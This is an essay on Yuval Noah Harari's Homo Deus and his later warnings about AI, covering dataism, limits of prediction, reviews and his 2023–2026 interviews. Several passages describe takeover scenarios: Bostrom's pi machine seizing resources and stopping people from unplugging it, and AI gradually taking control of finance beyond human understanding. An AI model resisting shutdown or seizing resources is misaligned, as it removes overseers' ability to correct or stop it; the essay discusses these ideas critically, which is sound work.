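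Y is a child's actual grade average, X is everything the data contain about that child, and f(X) is the prediction. E(Y | X) is the true mean of Y among children with identical data. A better algorithm or more training examples can bring the prediction closer to that mean, but neither can reduce Var(Y | X), the spread of grade averages among those children.

The interviews show where that spread comes from. The program predicted that a boy called Charles would average 3.15 out of 4, but he got 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. Bella's father died unexpectedly after the researchers had collected the data, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available, but the two fought physically,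 and her mother sometimes called the police.

Harari could fairly reply that surveys are crude and that constant monitoring would have picked up Hennessey's distress. A contest with 2,121 training cases doesn't establish a limit on what companies with billions of users can predict. Still, no sensor on Bella at age nine could have recorded a death that happened years later. Collecting more facts about each person also makes learning harder unless the number of people grows too. Even if all 12,942 items had been yes-or-no questions, they would have allowed more combinations of answers than the number of people who have ever lived.

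Language models can predict more from richer material, such as essays, which can include details that multiple-choice questions leave out. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) reports that models predicted people's cognitive ability and education from their childhood essays about as well as genetic data or expert judgement did, or better. But all the writers were born in Britain in 1958, so the result may not hold for today's pupils. Cognitive ability is also a more stable thing to predict than the future of a marriage.

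People can now ask chatbots for advice, which is more direct than what Harari pictured. He imagined a system that would silently monitor people and see through the stories they tell about themselves. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband mostly gives it her own account of the marriage, so the advice starts from the self-description that Harari expected machines to bypass.

### The doctrine of dataism

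The columnist David Brooks used the word "dataism" before Harari did, in a New York Times column of February 2013. Brooks meant a set of cultural assumptions: that people should measure everything they can, that data filter out emotion and ideology, and that data will help people predict the future. He was sceptical, although he praised data for exposing false intuitions. His main example was the belief in basketball players' hot streaks, which a famous study had attributed to chance. Two economists later showed that the study's method was biased against finding streaks, so the belief may be correct.

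In the talk with Myers, Harari claims that Facebook could decide an American election if it wanted to. It would need to find perhaps 100,000 undecided voters in Pennsylvania and work out what to say to each. Brooks also cites relevant research on the 2004 election, in which 1,000 extra television commercials in a county produced an advantage of only 0.19 per cent of the vote. Personal messages might work better than television, but persuading undecided voters is harder than identifying them.

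Harari turns Brooks's cultural assumptions into a doctrine about the universe. In his account, Dataists believe that the universe consists of data flows and that a thing's value depends on how much it contributes to data processing. To them, *King Lear* and the flu virus are both patterns of data that the same tools can analyse. They see the human species as a single data-processing system, with individual people as its chips, and history as the improvement of that system in four ways.

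- It gained more processors, as when villages grew into cities.
- The processors became more varied. Farmers, priests and doctors know different things and can produce ideas together that none would have had alone.
- More connections formed between them, for example through trade.
- Data moved more freely along the connections, once merchants could travel without fear of robbers or suspicious rulers.

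In Harari's dataist retelling of the Cold War, capitalism won because markets spread decisions among millions of buyers and sellers, while Soviet planners tried to process all the data in one place. On this view, a dataist would drop markets and democracies as soon as something else processed data better.

Like other religions in Harari's sense, dataism has commandments. Believers should maximise the flow of data by connecting to more media and by producing and consuming more information. They should also connect everything else to the system, including people who would rather stay out. The result would be an "Internet-of-All-Things" that might spread from Earth across the galaxy and beyond. In a passage Chace quotes, Harari compares it to God, because it would be everywhere and control everything, and "humans are destined to merge into it".

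Harari considers freedom of information the first really new value since the French Revolution. He distinguishes it from freedom of expression, which belongs to people and includes the right to keep quiet. Freedom of information belongs to the information itself, so a woman who keeps her medical records private is obstructing it.

### Techno-humanism

Techno-humanism, which the book presents as dataism's rival, keeps people at the centre. Its followers accept that *Homo sapiens* as we know it is finished but want to use technology to create a superior human. Harari thinks this undermines itself because humanists treat the human will as the source of all meaning, and once people can redesign their will, he writes, "we can always make it say something else". Sally, whose self-doubt stopped when she wore electrodes, would have to decide which inner voices to keep, but the electrodes might also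 change the will she used to decide.

This is a real difficulty, but Harari overstates it. A smoker who takes a drug to stop her cravings is changing what she wants, but nobody would call this incoherent, because she is acting on a settled wish to be rid of them. Techno-humanists would be in trouble only if they opened every desire to revision at once, leaving no settled desire to guide their choices. Dataists avoid the difficulty by no longer treating the human will as an authority.

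### Does anyone believe it?

A review in Public Discourse objects to Harari's "odd use" of the word religion for any statement of values. It breaks dataism down into his own algorithmic view of life and two value judgements: that more complex information structures are better than simpler ones, and that information wants to be free. Neither judgement would follow even if biologists proved that organisms are algorithms. Chace also doubts whether data distinguished only by quantity and complexity could ever become sovereign. No one would revere a disk full of random numbers, though it can hold as much data as a library.

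Believers in dataism are also hard to find. Harari has suggested Aaron Swartz as its first martyr. Swartz was an American programmer who killed himself in 2013 while facing prosecution for downloading academic articles in bulk. But he campaigned to let people read research, which is an ordinary humanist aim. Technology companies collect data eagerly but guard them from competitors, although a dataist should regard blocking the flow of data as a sin. In *Personal Data as a Human Right*, Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) use the label "DatAIsm" for a system that reduces persons to datapoints in order to predict and control them. However, they oppose this system, and they describe it as a way of doing business that needs no faith.

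Harari's own forecast about privacy doesn't depend on faith in dataism either. In an interview in Noema, he predicts that people will let companies or governments monitor their bodies around the clock because this could detect a cancer when the first cells start to spread. People could accept this monitoring because they want to stay alive, without believing that the universe consists of data.

Harari denies endorsing dataism. "I'm not saying singularity or dataism are good," he told Noema, where "singularity" refers to a point at which technology makes all present assumptions about humans irrelevant. But in the essay about Jolie he writes in his own voice that computers "know you better than you know yourself". He seems to accept much of the dataists' description of people without endorsing their values, and Public Discourse reasonably complains that his position is unclear.

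Harari argues that algorithms could gain authority even if they know less than people believe. He told Noema there was "a good chance" that the algorithms' supreme authority would be "just a myth", which people would believe and act on anyway. In the 2016 essay he pointed out that Christianity and communism had spread despite their factual mistakes, so dataism might too. If he is right, weak results like those of the Fragile Families contest would not stop people from deferring to algorithms.

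This doesn't fit Google Maps well, since people came to trust the app because it worked. An app that kept sending drivers into traffic jams would lose them. The myth could survive more easily in banking and recruitment, which are also Harari's examples. A bank never learns whether the applicants its algorithm rejected would have repaid their loans, so it can't check that part of the algorithm's record. Harari told Noema that such a system might turn someone down "because you are you", with nobody else in the same position. Lundberg and colleagues' analysis suggests otherwise, since a statistical prediction about one person is an estimate of the average for everyone with the same data. The rejected applicant therefore belongs to a group, but its members have no name for it and no way to find one another, which leaves them as powerless as Harari feared.

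Prospect (2016) calls Harari's critique of liberalism "based on a caricature". In Harari's account, liberals trust individual choice because they believe in free will and think nobody can know a person better than that person does. Many liberals rely on neither belief. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if it is not the best in itself. In liberal countries, a competent adult may refuse treatment even though doctors know more about disease. An algorithm that gave better advice than any doctor would not by itself change that right.

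Harari's best reply is that people could keep the right but lose the ability to use it. He told Nautilus that after a couple of years of following Google Maps "you no longer know your city", and that people who keep accepting recommendations about work or marriage may likewise lose the ability to decide for themselves. He would gladly let computers drive cars, since human error causes almost all road accidents, but he thinks it a bad idea to let them decide whom we marry or vote for, even though he expects their choices to be better on average. He asks what would become of our idea of humanity if Hamlet took out his phone and asked Siri what to do. The question is troubling only if making a decision has value beyond getting the right answer, and Harari agrees with Mill that it does.

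## AI as a slow historical change: how the book was received and what Harari says now

Harari expected people to give up their authority gradually, as they relied on devices for directions and recommendations. In the book's opening chapter, he predicts that people will merge with machines step by step, until their descendants realise that they have become a different kind of animal. He writes that *Homo sapiens* is "not going to be exterminated by a robot revolt". He thinks the gradual change has already begun, as people let their phones manage more of their day and try more effective antidepressants.

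In the transcript by Harari and Myers, Harari says *Homo sapiens* will very likely disappear "within a century or two", because some people will upgrade themselves into something more different from us than we are from Neanderthals. When an audience member asked who would control the algorithms, he answered that humans would very likely stay in control in the short term, but that algorithms might later become "so sophisticated that humans just can't understand them". Authority would then pass even from the elite to the algorithms.

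Harari ends Homo Deus by sorting the world's problems by time scale. He says the main concerns are the Middle East and Europe's refugees over months, and climate change, inequality and jobs over decades. The rise of data processing and the separation of intelligence from consciousness overshadow everything else only on the longest view. AI therefore appears both as a threat to jobs within decades and as a possible successor to humankind much later.

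One advantage of this long view is that it includes gradual changes that nobody decided on. Nobody decided that drivers should lose their sense of direction, and someone watching only for a dramatic seizure of power would have missed it. The shift of authority from God to human feelings, which Harari uses as his model, was also gradual, taking place over centuries rather than on a particular date.

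But governments have no deadline for responding to a process that takes centuries. Hardeep Puri, an Indian diplomat in the audience, told Harari that he was "flying at 30,000 feet" while India and China had to cope with poverty and new technology on the ground. Harari agreed that people should think about the consequences at once, but he had no solution, and he wanted them to think about social and political questions, "not about the technical issues". One of those technical issues is how to make a powerful AI system do what its makers intend and let them switch it off. Historians don't have to solve that problem, but unless someone does, parliaments can't decide how such systems are used.

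Harari even gave countries a reason to speed up their AI programmes, although nine years later he was asking people not to race. He said the Middle East had missed the train of the Industrial Revolution and had suffered more than a hundred years of occupation and exploitation as a result. A second train, carrying genetics and artificial intelligence, was now about to leave.

### Bostrom's pi machine

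The book also mentions a faster, more violent ending, but presents it as other people's scenario. After describing a mass of useless humans whom the system keeps fed and entertained, Harari reports that some thinkers, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, doubt that humans would survive long enough for that. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines far more intelligent than people. In the version Harari retells, a company builds the first such machine and tests it by having it calculate pi, a seemingly harmless task. The machine wipes out humanity, conquers the galaxy and turns everything it finds into a computer for calculating more digits.

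Pi has infinitely many digits, so the task of calculating them never ends. More computers produce more digits, people use land and energy that computers could use, and an unplugged machine produces nothing. A system that pursued only this goal could therefore calculate more digits by seizing resources and stopping anyone from interfering, without hating anybody or feeling anything.

This scenario is a pure case of intelligence decoupled from consciousness, since the machine is extremely intelligent and doesn't need to be conscious. Harari already had all the premises he needed to take it seriously in 2016. He notes that it would be very hard for people to control the motives of a system cleverer than themselves, then returns to his own account of slower change.

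### Readers and reviewers

Harari's books have together sold more than 50 million copies in 65 languages, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Yuval Noah Harari*. In October 2024, the podcast host Rich Roll put the total at 45 million, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think*. The historian Daniel Immerwahr, in a critical essay on Harari's warnings about AI, writes that *Sapiens* alone has sold more than 25 million, so *Homo Deus* and the other books probably account for less than half of the total. Immerwahr adds that Harari employs about 15 people to organise his affairs and promote his ideas.

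*Time* magazine put *Homo Deus* among its ten best non-fiction books of 2017. Bill Gates reviewed it on his blog that May. He was more hopeful than Harari, and was most interested in how people would find purpose once they no longer had to fight disease and poverty.

Professional reviewers mostly enjoyed the book but disagreed about how far to trust it. John Thornhill, in the Financial Times, was thrilled to see Harari "trample so freely across so many disciplines". The Economist's reviewer objected to this range, calling the book "a glib work" full of unsatisfactory generalisations. Jennifer Senior of the New York Times admired Harari's gift for bringing material together but warned readers against "the easy charms of potted history". David Berlinski, an American writer on mathematics and a critic of Darwin's theory, wrote a hostile review in Inference titled *Godzooks*.

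Hesketh, who objected to the claim that organisms are algorithms, comes closest to separating the book's strong parts from its weak ones. He calls it big history, a genre that starts with the Big Bang and usually ends with advice on saving the species. He thinks Harari's "half-baked evolutionary history" adds nothing to the argument, but that most readers will find the last hundred pages, on algorithms and the near future, quite insightful. He wrote in 2018, just after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress. Some senators plainly did not understand how Facebook worked, and Zuckerberg blamed forbidden advertisements on AI tools that had not developed quickly enough. Hesketh's division seems right, because the later chapters rest on what companies and their customers do, which readers can check without accepting any theory of evolution.

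Reviewers also disagreed about whether Harari was warning readers. Hesketh found Harari's invitation to prevent these futures half-hearted, and at odds with a tone that neither welcomes nor laments them. Given how humans have treated other animals, though, he found Harari's shrugs about the end of humanity "rather refreshing". In his Guardian review, the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman noticed the same "lofty insouciance", which he said appealed to him but might not appeal to everyone. The New York Times ran Siddhartha Mukherjee's review under the headline "The Future of Humans? One Forecaster Calls for Obsolescence".

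The journalist Carole Cadwalladr, who interviewed Harari in 2015, took his ideas as a warning. In her introduction to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), an edited conversation from a London event, she writes that he "correctly diagnosed the threat Silicon Valley posed". She describes herself as pretty sceptical of people who predict an AI catastrophe, so her praise is for his judgement of the companies.

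### Could anything prove the book wrong?

Harari's caveats make *Homo Deus* very hard to refute as a forecast. He offers only possibilities, and he allows a century or two for the changes he describes, so the book would not be proved wrong if people were still recognisably human in 2100.

Harari defends himself by arguing that technology leaves people a choice. He showed Myers's audience a satellite photograph of East Asia at night, in which South Korea is bright and North Korea is as dark as the sea. He said the two countries have the same people, climate and history, and both know about electricity, but they chose to use it differently. Communists, fascists and liberals likewise all used trains and radio. This belief gives him good reason to describe several futures and let readers choose among them.

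That defence is partly fair, but a set of possibilities doesn't have the scientific authority that Harari gives his premises. Some of the book can also still be tested. If companies went on collecting data and improving their advice for another thirty years, and people still chose their own careers and spouses, Harari would be wrong about deference, even if he meant it as a possibility rather than a prophecy.

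### From obedient robots to alien agents

In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), Harari still treated machines as tools. He wrote that people should fear robots because robots will probably always obey their masters, so the danger lies in a cruel or stupid master. He wanted laws on who owns data and thought every dollar spent on improving AI should be matched by a dollar spent on developing human consciousness.

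Harari stopped describing AI as an obedient robot once chatbots could write. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, an American group that works on catastrophic risks. Harari gave his reasons that spring in an essay for The Economist, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*. He wrote that people had always feared machines that would use physical means to kill, enslave or replace them. But in the previous couple of years, he argued, AI had learned to generate words, sounds and images, and had thereby "hacked the operating system of our civilisation".

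The mechanism was new, but it follows from one of his oldest ideas. *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus* argue that nations, gods and money exist because people tell one another stories about them. If so, a machine that tells better stories than people do can change religions and currencies without robot soldiers. *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (Klein, 2026) suggests that Harari has one major topic, cooperation. That would explain why AI's progress in language alarmed him more than progress in robotics had.

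By September 2023, Harari was comparing AI to an alien invasion, except that "instead of coming from outer space, it's coming from California", as quoted in the headline of Taylor (2023), *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat that could wipe us*. He has since preferred "alien intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" suggests something its makers understand and control.

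*Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, developed this into a theory. Harari attacks what he calls the naive view of information, the belief that collecting more of it brings people closer to the truth and so makes them wiser. He argues that information has mainly connected people throughout history, and that a false story can do this as well as a true one. The printing press spread science, but it also spread *The Hammer of the Witches*, a manual for witch-hunters that sold far better than Copernicus. Finding the truth requires institutions that look for their own mistakes, such as courts, newspapers and scientific journals.

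*Nexus* thus shows that Harari doesn't share the dataists' faith in the free flow of data. The book also returns to Bostrom, this time to his thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips, which Harari now compares with a real case. Facebook's managers set their algorithms to keep users engaged, and the algorithms learned that outrage did this well. In Myanmar they spread hatred of the Rohingya minority before the massacres of 2017, though nobody at Facebook had asked for that. The control problem, which Harari had reported in passing in 2016, is now part of his own argument.

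His central claim since then has been that AI is an agent, not a tool. *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Gardels's interview about *Nexus*, uses the phrase "an alien agent". Harari explained the claim more fully to Jiménez Barca in Lisbon in July 2026 (*Yuval Noah Harari*, 2026). He said that a knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or murder someone, and nuclear energy cannot decide whether to light a city or destroy it. An AI weapon on a drone, however, could decide which building to hit and could also invent another weapon.

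The first half of that definition is too weak. In *Homo Deus* any algorithm makes decisions, and the bank software that Harari described in 2017 was already refusing loans for reasons nobody at the bank could explain. Invention is a better test, and his example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in March 2016 by finding a new way to play. That match took place six months before the English edition of *Homo Deus* came out, so part of his evidence for agency is as old as the book, though he later gave it more weight.

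### Ten years, or 2028

Harari's timescale has shortened from a century or two to a decade. In August 2026 he gave an interview to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, who had recently spoken to Elon Musk. Musk had predicted that AI would far surpass human intelligence within ten years and that people would hardly keep control of it. Harari thought this quite likely on present trends, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026).

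Some reports of the interview went further. ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), a Russian translation, opens with a summary in which Harari expects that humanity could lose control of AI as early as 2028. In the translated interview itself, he says that AI will take over in ten years if the race continues, but that this is not inevitable. The 2028 date seems to come from a milder remark, quoted in El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a Chilean report, that by then we might have crossed some critical thresholds. People could cross such a threshold and still be in charge for years, though with fewer ways to turn back. In 2024, according to *Yuval Noah Harari* on the website Boys Who Cried AI, he had made a narrower forecast that AIs would quite likely play a bigger role than humans in the 2028 American presidential election. It will soon be possible to judge that forecast,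 although people may disagree about what counts as a bigger role.

Even Harari's ten-year figure is uncertain. When Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, asked him in London in October how much time was left to act, he said, "Nobody has any idea." The figure is best read as a measure of his alarm.

The takeover Harari described to Minton Beddoes happens peacefully, through finance. Financial instruments have grown so complicated that few people understand them, but AI handles the complexity easily, so people will hand it more and more decisions. It will then devise instruments that no human can follow. In the next crash, advisers will tell a president that the markets have collapsed, that they don't know why, and that the AI recommends a step for reasons nobody can understand. The president will be in the same position as the loan applicant in Harari's 2017 example. People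 will be like cows, whose lives depend on cheques and shares they cannot understand.

Minton Beddoes objected that people would surely lose faith in such a system, as they did in 2008. Harari replied that trust would move from humans to AI, and that this had already begun with cryptocurrencies and social media feeds. Neither example is convincing. A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin runs on rules that people wrote and anyone can inspect, unlike an AI that nobody understands. People scroll through a feed because it amuses them, which takes much less trust than letting it manage their pensions. Harari's point about complexity is stronger, since a government might depend on a system it distrusted if it had no other way to run the economy.

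Harari also accuses Musk of contradicting himself, because Musk expects AI to rule the world in ten years yet worries about a civil war over immigration in Britain in twenty. But someone unsure whether AI will take over can sensibly worry about both. Harari makes a stronger point when he says it is irresponsible for the richest man in the world, who also heads an AI company, to talk of inevitability.

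The philosopher Slavoj Žižek accepts much of this picture. In *HARARI'S 2030s* (Žižek, 2026), he replies to a short talk in which Harari predicted that the world would be unrecognisable by 2030. He agrees that humanity as we have known it is ending because language is beginning to act independently of the people who used it. He adds that the real 2030 will also be unrecognisable to those who believe Harari's description of it.

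Harari has changed his dates more than his view of where the danger lies. He never believed in killer robots, and in the summer of 2026 he still thought that people should fear American technology companies more, according to Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), a Slovenian version of an interview by Nicola Abé. He still talks to those companies. In November, The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026) presented a conversation between him and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, on a Microsoft website.

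He also still looks for human worth in what people feel. According to Digital Watch's summary, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he argued at Davos in January 2026 that AI would take over everything made of words, including laws, books and religions, and that humans might keep their value only through feelings and a wisdom of the body that words don't capture. He called AIs immigrants that need no visa, and wanted countries to decide at once whether to recognise them as legal persons. In 2016 he had imagined an algorithm owning a transport empire. By August 2026 he wanted to prevent such ownership by banning legal personhood for AI, and to ban AI from posing as human, according to a second-hand account of his Economist interview, cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI*. Legislatures can vote on these proposals, which are more concrete than thinking about social implications, and he urged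 Americans to question candidates about such matters before the midterm elections.

Ressa asked Harari whether AI development should stop or pause. "This is obviously not what we advocate," he answered, explaining that existing AI can do a lot of good in medicine and transport. This is consistent with the 2023 letter, which called for a halt only to the largest training runs. In both cases he opposes the race towards superintelligence, which he called "ideological, almost religious".

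Harari told The Nerve's audience that he opposes it because no less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one, and chickens don't control humans. This argument is weaker than it seems. Ministers direct scientists who are cleverer than they are, because laws, salaries and other people back them up. The chicken comparison also involves an animal that likes eating chickens, and Harari, who separates intelligence from feeling, has no grounds to assume that a clever machine will have appetites. Bostrom's pi machine fills this gap in the argument, because it needs no appetite beyond the task someone gave it.

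If Harari is right that AI can make its own decisions, his old defence against fatalism no longer works. In 2017 he could reassure people that electricity "did not come with a political manual" and that they would decide how to use it. He now argues that once AI exceeds human intelligence, nobody will be able to correct a bad choice. People would have to choose before then, which is why he insists both that they are still in control in 2026 and that they should not build such an AI at all.
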